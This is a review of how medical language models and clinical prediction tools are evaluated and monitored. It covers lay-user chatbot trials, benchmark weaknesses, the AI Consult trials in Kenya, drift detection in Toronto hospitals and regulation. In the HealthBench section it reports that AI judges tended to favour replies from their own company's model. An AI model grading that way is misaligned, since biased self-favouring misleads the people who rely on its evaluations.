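*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when ordinary people use these models. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, and 1,298 UK adults each played the patient in up to two of them. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

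The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots or to a control group, who could use whatever they normally would at home, such as an internet search. They collected 600 responses per group between August and October 2024. They also gave each model the full scenarios with no human user.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 340 | 343 | 314 | 301 |
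| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | – |

In every chatbot group, fewer than 34.5% of the participants' final answers included a relevant condition. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of including one. If a third of the chatbot users' answers included a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group's did. The groups did about equally well at choosing what to do, with around 43% of answers right, compared with 20% for guessing.

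Information was lost at two stages. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when working alone but in only 69% of conversations, a drop of 26 percentage points. The rate fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16, the participant's first message left out important information, and only seven of those participants added more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the same kind of brain bleed in very similar words, and one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

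Participants also had trouble recognising good advice. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

Exam scores did not predict these failures. The team picked 236 MedQA questions on the same conditions as the scenarios. Some models scored over 80% on the questions matching a scenario that fewer than 20% of their users answered correctly. Tests with AI-simulated patients in place of the participants weren't much better at predicting how real people would do. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, but they did well on different scenarios from real people.

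The participants were not ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully or be too frightened to think clearly. The models are also two years old. The study tested only three, so it can't show whether a much better model would help its users more. It does show that a developer can't find this out by giving the model the whole case.

### Small changes to examination questions

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether models could still answer MedQA questions without a familiar correct option. They replaced the right answer in 100 questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now correct for 68 of them.

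| Model | Correct before, out of 68 | Correct after | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 9 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 | 38 |

The two models whose scores dropped least, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, were the ones designed to reason at length before answering. Bedi and colleagues take the drops as a sign that models partly match patterns instead of reasoning. Another possible explanation is that "none of the other answers" is seldom correct in real exams, so choosing the closest remaining option is usually sensible. Either way, the original scores depended on having the correct answer listed as an option, and patients don't provide such a list.

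Newer models still show the weakness, but less of it. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) ran a similar test on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They chose a wrong option about 8% to 17% of the time, compared with 16% to 57% on the changed questions for the models in the 2025 study. The two tests aren't quite comparable. Afrasyab's instructions hinted that the right answer might be missing, which made the task easier. But he counted "none of the other answers" as correct for all 100 of his questions, whereas the clinician in the earlier study rejected 32 of 100, so some of the newer models' answers marked wrong may have been defensible.

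Other changes to the questions still cause large drops in accuracy. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) added misleading medical information to questions, and average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A patient convinced of a wrong diagnosis could mislead a model in much the same way.

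In Nananukul and Kejriwal's tests, removing the answer choices lowered average accuracy from 82.3% to 50.9%. Part of that drop probably comes from questions that have several reasonable answers once the choices are gone.

### Have the models seen the questions before?

Language models learn from text from across the internet, and the main medical benchmarks are public. The training text may therefore include the test questions and their answers. Researchers call this form of leakage contamination. It is hard to rule out because most companies don't publish their training text.

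If a model has memorised a quarter of a benchmark's questions and gets 80% of the others right, it scores 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 80% = 85%, five points above its accuracy on the questions it has not memorised.

Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for contamination by showing models only the four answer choices and asking them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models did this for about one question in four. But their accuracy stayed high on the questions they couldn't reconstruct, so memorisation is unlikely to explain most of their high scores. The test is indirect, because a model can sometimes guess a question from distinctive choices, and it may have learned from a question that it can't reproduce.

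Fresh questions avoid the problem for a while. Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, introduced MedEvalArena, a benchmark that researchers can regenerate with new questions.

### Who decides whether a long answer is good?

An exam answer can be marked right or wrong against a key, but a chatbot's reply to a worried parent has no single label to compare it with. The reply might give the right diagnosis but leave out a warning sign and recommend an unnecessary test. Sensitivity and the AUROC therefore can't be calculated directly.

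HealthBench, a widely used set of graded conversations, gives each reply points for meeting certain criteria. An AI model usually does the marking because doctors can't read thousands of replies, so the score depends partly on the marker.

Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations and checked whether models noticed that information was missing. Four AI judges and two independent clinicians marked a sample of 50 replies. The AI judges approved 66% to 84% of them, while one clinician approved 70% and the other approved 52%. AI judges also tended to favour replies from their own company's model, and leaving out their verdicts on those replies changed which model looked safest.

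The deletions were crude, and 14 of the 33 different messages in the sample could still be answered properly. But the gap between the AI judges and the clinicians was wider when Afrasyab looked only at medical questions that did lack important information.

Patient ratings are also a flawed measure of answer quality. In *Faithful or Just Plausible* (2026), five doctors and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The doctors saw clear differences in quality, while the laypeople rated all three chatbots about equally well.

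### AI Consult in Kenya

The largest body of evidence from live care comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. A tool called AI Consult reads the officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must read a red warning before continuing but doesn't have to follow it.

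Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without AI Consult, a tool that used GPT-4o. Doctors who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors with the tool, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. When GPT-4.1 did the reviewing, the reductions were larger, at 19% and 22%.

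At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the other patients said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. AI Consult also prompts officers to fill gaps in their notes, so some of the apparent improvement in care may be better record-keeping. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested whether patients did better when clinicians used AI Consult. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

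| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with AI Consult (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the two groups were distributed differently across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other. The plausible effect ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so the tool may help a little but is unlikely to help a lot.

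Other results were more favourable. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when officers had used the tool. Antibiotic costs fell by about $0.15 per patient, while running the model cost $0.04. The investigators found no serious harm caused by AI Consult, although the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

Experts rated 92% of 1,000 red warnings as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but officers fully followed only 20% of them and partly followed another 57%. The quality of the advice therefore doesn't seem to be the main thing that limited the tool's benefit. The trial may also have missed some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that AI Consult helped an officer catch an infant's heart defect that she says she would otherwise have missed. Missing such a defect might not count as a treatment failure within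 two weeks.

Penda's experience also shows why the model with the best score may not be the most useful one. OpenAI reports that o3, a reasoning model, scored twice as high on HealthBench as the earlier GPT-4o. But Korom and colleagues explain that Penda preferred fast answers to the more careful ones that reasoning models give, because advice is hard to act on if it arrives after the officer has explained the treatment. Officers used an earlier version of AI Consult, which they had to open themselves, in only about 60% of visits.

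### Other studies with patients

Smaller studies from late 2026 are mostly encouraging, but few of them measured patients' health:

- Google's chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients while doctors watched. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the doctors never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, but in up to six conversations they stepped in to correct the chatbot or add something. There was no comparison group, so the study can't show whether a doctor or nurse would have done better.
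- Patients who received AI-written summaries in plain language before seeing a neurosurgeon reported better conversations, according to Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-generated pre-visit summaries improved communication outcomes in neurosurgical consultations*.
- Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs*, enrolled 45 dialysis patients in South Korea. A chatbot that used each patient's own clinical data met their information needs better than a general one, but not significantly better than standard care. With 14 patients per group completing the study, only a large difference would have shown up.

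Examination scores also do not measure the cost of care, so a model loses no marks on MedQA for recommending too many scans. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) reports that across 200 cases, the tests and referrals that models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those that doctors recommended.

### Same name, different model

Hospitals usually connect over the internet to a language model running on the vendor's computers. The vendor can replace the model without changing its name, so a hospital that tested it in March may be using a different one in June. Nananukul and Kejriwal warn that vendors update these services without notice, so they recorded the exact model identifier and time of every request.

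The Oxford study and the Kenyan trial both used "GPT-4o", but their results describe different models. The Oxford team finished collecting data in October 2024, while the trial used a version released in May 2025.

*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) examined 11,628 publications from January 2023 to June 2026 and found that only 2.5% were randomised trials or other studies of comparable strength. Of the 58 randomised trials that named a model, half gave too little detail to identify the version. The median trial tested a model that was 21 months old when the results came out.

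According to Bin Tareaf and colleagues, slow research isn't the main reason that randomised trials test outdated models. They found that 62% of the trials had tested a model family that its developer had discontinued. Among studies of families still under development, the trials were about as current as the other studies, but only 22 trials had tested such a family, so this comparison is uncertain.

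A hospital can avoid unannounced changes by running a downloadable model on its own computers, which also keeps patients' records in the building. However, this usually means somewhat lower accuracy. In September 2026, the smaller models that are easiest to run this way scored 8.7 percentage points lower on examination questions than larger models from the same companies.

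## How can a hospital check a model before launch and keep checking it?

A hospital can test a model in four ways before anyone acts on its output. The first three use past records, so the developers may be able to supply the results. The fourth uses the hospital's own live data. The table lists them from least to most revealing:

| Check | What it can catch | What it can't catch | Patients with the event |
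|---|---|---|---|
| Split by time | Losses from changes in coding, treatment or testing at the developers' hospital | Differences at other hospitals; changes that haven't happened yet | 100–200 in the latest period |
| Whole hospitals left out | Variation between hospitals; reliance on features of one hospital | Shortcuts that all the hospitals share | 100–200 in each hospital left out |
| External data | Failure with other patients, equipment and record-keeping | Faults in the buyer's own data feed | 100–200 in the external data |
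| Silent run | Local faults in the feed; local accuracy; number of alerts | How staff will respond; later changes | None to check the feed, 100–200 to check accuracy |

The numbers in the last column come from a rule of thumb that Van Calster and colleagues cite in their 2023 paper, which asks for at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome group. That group is usually the patients who have the event. The next table shows why fewer isn't enough. It gives approximate 95% intervals for a model whose measured results are an AUROC of 0.80, a sensitivity of 80% and exactly as many events as predicted, if 10% of patients have the event:

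| Patients with the event | AUROC | Sensitivity | Observed/expected events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.69–0.91 | 64–96% | 0.69–1.45 |
| 100 | 0.75–0.85 | 72–88% | 0.83–1.20 |
| 200 | 0.76–0.84 | 74–86% | 0.88–1.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.78–0.82 | 78–82% | 0.94–1.06 |

With 25 events, a hospital can't tell a good model from a mediocre one.

### Tests on past records

Developers might split the records by time, training a model on those up to 2023 and testing it on those from 2024 and 2025. Many instead use ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the records into ten parts and tests the model on each part after training it on the other nine. This usually mixes the years, so the model is never tested on a later period than it was trained on. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review by Guan and colleagues, warns that cross-validation is a limited guide to long-term reliability.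 A split by time is better, but it only tests the changes that occurred in those years, so a test on 2018 data could not have shown how COVID-19 would affect a model's performance.

Leaving out one hospital at a time takes more work, because developers must train a new model each round. Suppose developers with data from five hospitals get AUROCs of 0.82, 0.81, 0.80, 0.79 and 0.63. The average of 0.77 looks respectable, but the model tested at the fifth hospital performed poorly. A buyer should ask for all five figures and find out which hospital is most like its own.

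External data from many places give a better idea of the range. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of death from COVID-19 that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. For each measure, the researchers also calculated a 95% prediction interval, the range to expect in a new group:

| | Average | Range to expect in a new group |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.63–0.87 |
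| Observed/expected deaths | 0.65 | 0.23–1.89 |
| Calibration slope | 0.50 | 0.34–0.66 |

A new hospital might therefore see less than a quarter of the predicted deaths or almost twice as many, and the average is of little use in predicting which.

A low external score can reflect the mix of patients rather than a flaw in the model. In a study of 104 models for cardiovascular disease, the median AUROC fell from 0.76 in development to 0.64 on external data. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised it to 0.68, so about a third of the fall came from external patients being more alike and therefore harder to rank. The external data came from clinical trials, which tend to enrol similar people.

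Developers can also look for shortcuts within their own test set by matching patients who have the condition with similar patients who don't. One model detected hip fractures in X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, sex, pain and similar features, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched on the scanner and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52. Almost all of the model's apparent performance had come from information other than the fracture. This check doesn't require data from a second hospital, but it can only test for shortcuts that someone has thought of and has data on.

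### The silent run and the threshold

A hospital can start a silent run by checking the model's inputs, which can be done without outcome data. Staff choose 50 patients at random and compare every value the model received with what the patient's record showed at the time. They will quickly notice a field that is always empty. A fault that affects 5% of patients has a 92% chance of appearing at least once among the 50.

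Checking accuracy takes longer. Suppose a hospital admits 2,000 patients a month, and 40 of them develop sepsis. It will have 100 cases after two and a half months and 200 after five. The hospital can then see what each alarm threshold would mean for its staff:

| Threshold | Alerts a month | Correct alerts | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 300 | 32 | 11% | 80% |
| Middle | 100 | 20 | 20% | 50% |
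| High | 40 | 12 | 30% | 30% |

If nurses have time to check about 100 patients a month, the middle threshold suits them, although it misses half the cases. A hospital that finds this unacceptable needs more nurses or a better model. It can't rely on the vendor's preset threshold, which reflects other hospitals' patients and staffing. The hospital should choose the threshold using the first few months of data and check it on the rest, since a threshold tends to perform better on the patients used to choose it.

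The silent run can't show whether nurses will act on the alerts or whether patients will benefit. It also covers only the months in which it took place, so the hospital has to keep checking the model after launch.

### Monitoring with confirmed outcomes

Suppose the hospital chooses the middle threshold and launches the model, which produces 100 alerts a month with a PPV of 20%. The hospital wants to know if the PPV drops to 15%. One month of data isn't enough, because 15 correct alerts out of 100 could easily occur by chance when the true PPV is still 20%.

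The number of alerts needed depends on how sure the hospital wants to be. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size, it is:

n = [1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80) + 0.84 × √(0.15 × 0.85)]² / (0.20 − 0.15)² ≈ 470

At 100 alerts a month, that is nearly five months. In that time, staff would check about 23 more patients without sepsis than they would have at the old PPV. Larger falls show up sooner:

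| PPV falls from 20% to | Alerts needed | At 100 alerts a month | At 20 alerts a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 107 | 1 month | 5 months |
| 15% | 470 | 5 months | 2 years |
| 18% | 3,070 | 2½ years | 13 years |

This calculation treats 20% as a fixed standard, for example the lowest PPV at which the hospital thinks the alerts are worth the nurses' time. If the 20% is instead an estimate from 600 alerts in a six-month silent run, it is uncertain by about three percentage points either way, and detecting a fall to 15% would take about 1,700 new alerts. A hospital that decides in advance what PPV it needs can therefore detect the fall with far fewer alerts.

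Testing too often creates false alarms. If the hospital tests each month's alerts separately at the 5% level, it has about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A cumulative sum chart, which adds up small shortfalls from month to month, is better suited to monthly monitoring, provided the hospital sets the chart's limit to account for repeated checks.

In a very large hospital group with 10,000 alerts a month, a fall from 20% to 19% would be statistically significant but might not matter. Dolin and colleagues propose first choosing the largest acceptable fall, then testing whether the actual fall exceeds it.

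PPV also says nothing about the patients the model doesn't flag, so the hospital has to count missed cases separately. Calibration uses every patient, but the overall ratio of observed to expected events can hide errors that cancel out:

| Risk group | Patients | Predicted events | Observed events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 900 | 45 | 60 |
| High | 100 | 40 | 25 |
| All | 1,000 | 85 | 85 |

The overall ratio is a perfect 1.0, yet the high-risk patients' real risk is 25%, not the predicted 40%. Davis and colleagues warned of this in their 2022 paper on monitoring and also advised choosing measures that suit the model's purpose. For the suicide-risk model at Vanderbilt, the team tracked how many patients staff had to screen to find one at risk, because that determined whether a clinic would think the tool worthwhile.

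Averages can also hide a decline in one group of patients, and small groups are hard to monitor. If a group accounts for 10% of the alerts, collecting the 470 alerts from that group would take almost four years.

Outcomes after launch also reflect any treatment that the alerts prompted, so a falling PPV may be a sign of success.

### Monitoring without outcomes

Five months is a long time to wait, and some outcomes take longer to confirm. Hospitals can meanwhile watch the model's inputs and predictions.

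Counting missing fields is the simplest method and often the fastest. Suppose a model scores 200 patients a day and blood pressure is normally missing for 5% of them. If it is missing for 20% one morning, chance is not a plausible explanation, and the hospital can investigate that day. Missing inputs also accompanied worsening calibration in Kopanitsa's four systems.

The hospital can also use statistical tests to look for other changes in the inputs. To check one input, such as age, it compares this month's distribution with that of a reference period. To check many inputs together, it can use maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how similar patients are within each period and between the two. If patients from different periods resemble each other less than patients from the same period do, the inputs have probably shifted. With many inputs, however, the test may need a lot of patients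 to detect a change.

The third method estimates accuracy from the model's confidence. If the predicted risks are accurate, a model that sounds the alarm at a 90% risk of sepsis should be right nine times in ten, as should one that stays silent at a 10% risk. For the ten ward patients in the first section, averaging these probabilities gives an estimated accuracy of 78%, but the actual accuracy was 70%. The model's four alarms had an average predicted risk of 75%, but only two were correct.

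*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) explains that neural networks tend to be overconfident. MOVAL, the paper's tool for estimating a model's performance, first adjusts the model's confidence to match its accuracy on labelled cases from the original source. It adjusts each diagnosis separately, because a model is often too confident about common diagnoses and not confident enough about rare ones. In tests on photographs and medical images, MOVAL's estimates had 43% less error than those of earlier methods on real-world classification tasks. The research focused on changes in how images are made, such as a different scanner, so the result may not apply to other kinds of change.

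### Why inputs alone can't reveal concept drift

None of these methods can detect a change in risk among patients with the same inputs. Suppose a hospital starts using a new drug that halves every patient's risk of sepsis, and the drug isn't among the model's inputs. The inputs stay the same, so the model makes the same predictions with the same confidence. If the average predicted risk among flagged patients was 20%, the confidence method still estimates a PPV of 20%, although the real PPV is now 10%.

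In the notation of the first section, P(X) stays the same while P(Y|X) changes. Any calculation based only on X must then give the same result before and after the change, however many patients the hospital includes. Tests on inputs can detect an event like COVID-19, which changes both, but only through the change in P(X). Dolin and colleagues note that tests for covariate shift assume P(Y|X) is unchanged, and that hospitals usually can't verify this without outcomes.

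Even when the inputs do change, the right conclusion depends on why. Readings may be missing because nurses are seeing healthier patients and measuring less, or because a connection has failed. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, show what happens when a method assumes the wrong cause. Their example is a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. In one scenario, users really became less active. In another, a fault recorded zero activity for half of them. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines sensitivity and PPV:

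| What had changed | Assume no change in score | Assume the users changed | Assume the data feed changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The users | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The data feed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was right, but when the assumption was wrong, the estimate was worse than making no adjustment. The data aren't medical, but hospitals face the same ambiguity and can resolve it by recording faults in the data feed separately from changes in its values.

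A sensible hospital would use the quick methods as early warnings and still confirm some outcomes every month. If staff can't review every record, they can review a random sample, plus extra patients from any group whose inputs have changed.

### A test at seven Toronto hospitals

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested label-free monitoring on the records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. They built a neural network that used 91 inputs to predict each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. To detect data shifts, they applied the maximum mean discrepancy test to the network's predictions, which didn't require data on who had died.

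| Change | Did the detector find a shift? |
|---|---|
| Patients under 65 | Yes, larger for younger groups |
| Men compared with women | No |
| Patients from nursing homes or other acute hospitals | Yes |
| Model moved from community to academic hospitals | Yes |
| Model moved from academic to community hospitals | No |
| Fewer or more BNP and D-dimer blood tests | Yes |
| More sensitive troponin test | No |
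| COVID-19, whole period together | No |
| COVID-19, in 14-day windows | Yes, in April 2020 |

The length of the window can determine whether a shift is visible. The COVID-19 shift was visible during the first wave but disappeared when the team combined all the pandemic months.

Subasri and colleagues then used the recorded deaths to check whether the shifts had made the model's predictions worse. Performance fell sharply for some patient groups after changes in testing. After the shift in BNP testing, which doctors use to look for heart failure, the AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system and 0.23 for those with mental and neurodevelopmental disorders. After the shift in D-dimer testing, which doctors use to look for blood clots, it fell by 0.16 for digestive diseases and 0.11 for cancers. Moving the model from community to academic hospitals lowered the AUROC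 by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or over. For younger patients, the AUROC rose by 0.07 but the AUPRC fell by 0.26.

The detector was therefore useful, but it could only show that the predictions had changed. Without data on deaths, nobody could have known whether the predictions had become worse, or for which groups.

The team also replayed March 2019 to August 2020 as if the model were live, and updated it when the detector found a shift. This worked better than updating at fixed intervals or leaving the model alone. The best settings used the most recent 60 days of data, and longer training made the model overfit and forget older patterns. The paper reports an AUROC gain of 0.44 over the unchanged model during the pandemic. That can hardly be right, since the unchanged model would then have scored at most 0.56, close to chance, and the study's other training methods gained only 0.04 to 0.05.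 It is easier to believe that updating helped than that it helped this much. The team also appears to have chosen the settings on the same months it used to measure the gain, which would overstate how well updating works in real use.

### Choosing a repair

A hospital that finds a problem has several options:

| Repair | What changes | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the feed | The data reaching the model | An input is missing, late or in the wrong units | The team fixes a harmless fault and overlooks the real cause |
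| Recalibrate | One or two numbers that convert old risks into new ones | Ranking is still good but risks are too high or low | It hides a fault that someone should have fixed |
| Refit | The weights of the existing inputs | Some inputs now matter more or less | Too few recent events give unreliable weights |
| Retrain | The whole model, perhaps with new inputs | Practice or patients have changed a great deal | Overfitting, and learning from outcomes that the old model altered |
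| Switch off | Staff work without the model | It may be harming patients and nobody yet knows why | Patients lose any benefit, and staff may have come to rely on it |

The hospital should fix the data feed first, because the other repairs can otherwise make matters worse. Suppose a failed connection removes blood pressure from the data, and the model's risk estimates become too low. Recalibration would raise them to the right average, but once the connection was restored, the same correction would make every estimate too high.

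Recalibration is the easiest repair to estimate. The hospital fits the equation from the first section to its recent patients. If it finds that log-odds of sepsis = −0.5 + 0.8 × log-odds of predicted risk, a predicted risk of 80% becomes 65%, 50% becomes 38% and 10% becomes 9%. Recalibration can't improve the AUROC, but it changes how many patients exceed a fixed threshold, so staff should know in advance.

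Local recalibration isn't always desirable. Davis and colleagues distinguish models that guide treatment from those that compare hospitals' results. If each hospital recalibrated a model of expected deaths to its own patients, every hospital would appear average, including one with poor care. A central body therefore has to maintain such a model.

Many hospitals may be unable to recalibrate or retrain a model because the vendor's licence forbids it. They can still report the problem, change the threshold if the product allows it, or switch the model off.

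A hospital can fix some problems before they affect any patient. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, recommend that a team of clinicians and technical staff track planned changes, such as a new laboratory test or a software upgrade, and work out which models they will affect. The team can then remap an input on the day of the change. This takes expertise and constant attention, and it won't catch changes that nobody announced. Doctors and nurses may notice those first, but Davis, Embí and Matheny regard users' complaints as a last resort, because by then patients may have been harmed and staff may have stopped trusting the model.

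The hospital should also decide in advance who can switch a model off. Marcus Schabacker, who heads the US patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, raised this at a conference in November 2026, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). The article separates three decisions: overriding the model for one patient, suspending it across a unit, and bringing it back. A nurse may need to override the model within seconds, but a suspended model should stay off until someone has tested the repair.

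### The rules in late 2026

In the United States, a manufacturer may need new FDA clearance before making a significant change to an AI device. Since a device may need many updates, the FDA lets manufacturers seek approval for planned changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks for a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A change outside the plan may still need one.

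The rules for monitoring are less developed. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found a post-launch surveillance plan for only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools. Evidence from before launch is often limited too. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials.

In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use and detect changes over time, according to the law firm Covington (2025). In the fiscal year that began in October 2026, the agency plans to finalise its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life, according to Taylor (2026). In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked how to monitor devices that use generative AI.

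The FDA has also hired ECRI to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real use, under a contract ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December. Schabacker had said in November that it was looking for hospitals to take part, but gave no timetable. A shared national system could reveal problems that no single hospital has enough patients to detect, but for now hospitals can't rely on one.

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to keep collecting data on their devices after sale and to report serious incidents. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need an outside assessment. Manufacturers must monitor these systems throughout their life. Hospitals must monitor them in use, keep their logs for at least six months and report serious incidents to the manufacturer.

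The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced the vote for a package of simplifications in June. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, gives the new deadline for standalone high-risk systems as 2 December 2027. The position of medical devices is less settled because the EU is also revising its device rules. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that a parliamentary committee has approved changes to the Commission's proposal. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act package mostly provided more time. The delay means that monitoring in hospitals will depend largely on the existing device rules and the hospitals' own efforts for at least another year.

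British rules require a manufacturer to show that a device works as intended throughout its life. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of an expert group convened by the UK regulator. The group advises considering how fast and how severe a drift is before deciding how to respond.

### Is a model ever validated?

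Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is ever truly validated. Patients differ between hospitals, hospitals measure things differently, and both change over time. A good result therefore describes the model's performance in one place and period.

These differences can be large even among specialists. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, 26% of patients at cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the other centres. In another study, the share of women recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0% to 20% depending on which clinician asked, partly because clinicians disagreed about what counted. A model that learned from rough measurements can also do worse when a hospital takes more precise ones, because its weights no longer fit the data.

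Collins and colleagues add that people may wrongly take the word "validated" to mean that a model is approved for use. Some journals require external validation before they publish a new model, and Van Calster and colleagues fear this encourages developers to report one favourable result from one hospital.

Past tests are still useful. Van Calster and colleagues say that good, consistent results from tens of varied hospitals would be reassuring. A model with that record needs less local testing than one with a single good score, because a serious local failure is less likely. The hospital still needs to check its own data feed, which no other hospital can do for it.

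Small hospitals have too few patients for these checks, and hiring a data scientist wouldn't solve that. A hospital with 30 sepsis cases a year would need more than three years to collect 100, by which time the model or the hospital would probably have changed. With 20 alerts a month, it would take two years to detect the fall in PPV from 20% to 15%.

Davis and colleagues suggest that small hospitals could pool their data, perhaps through the networks that already exchange patients' records. Ten hospitals with 30 cases a year each would have 100 cases in four months. But pooling can hide a failure at one hospital. If nine hospitals have exactly as many events as predicted and the tenth has half as many, the combined ratio of actual to predicted events is 0.95, which looks fine. Each hospital still needs to watch for its own signs of trouble.

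Almost any hospital can afford several useful checks. Staff can compare the model's inputs for 50 patients with those patients' records, count missing fields every day and read each month's alerts. Before buying, the hospital can ask the vendor for results from hospitals of a similar size and speak to the staff there. It can also favour a simple model with few inputs, since less can go wrong. A hospital that can't manage even these checks has no way of noticing that a model has failed, so it would be safer not to use one for decisions where a mistake could seriously harm a patient.
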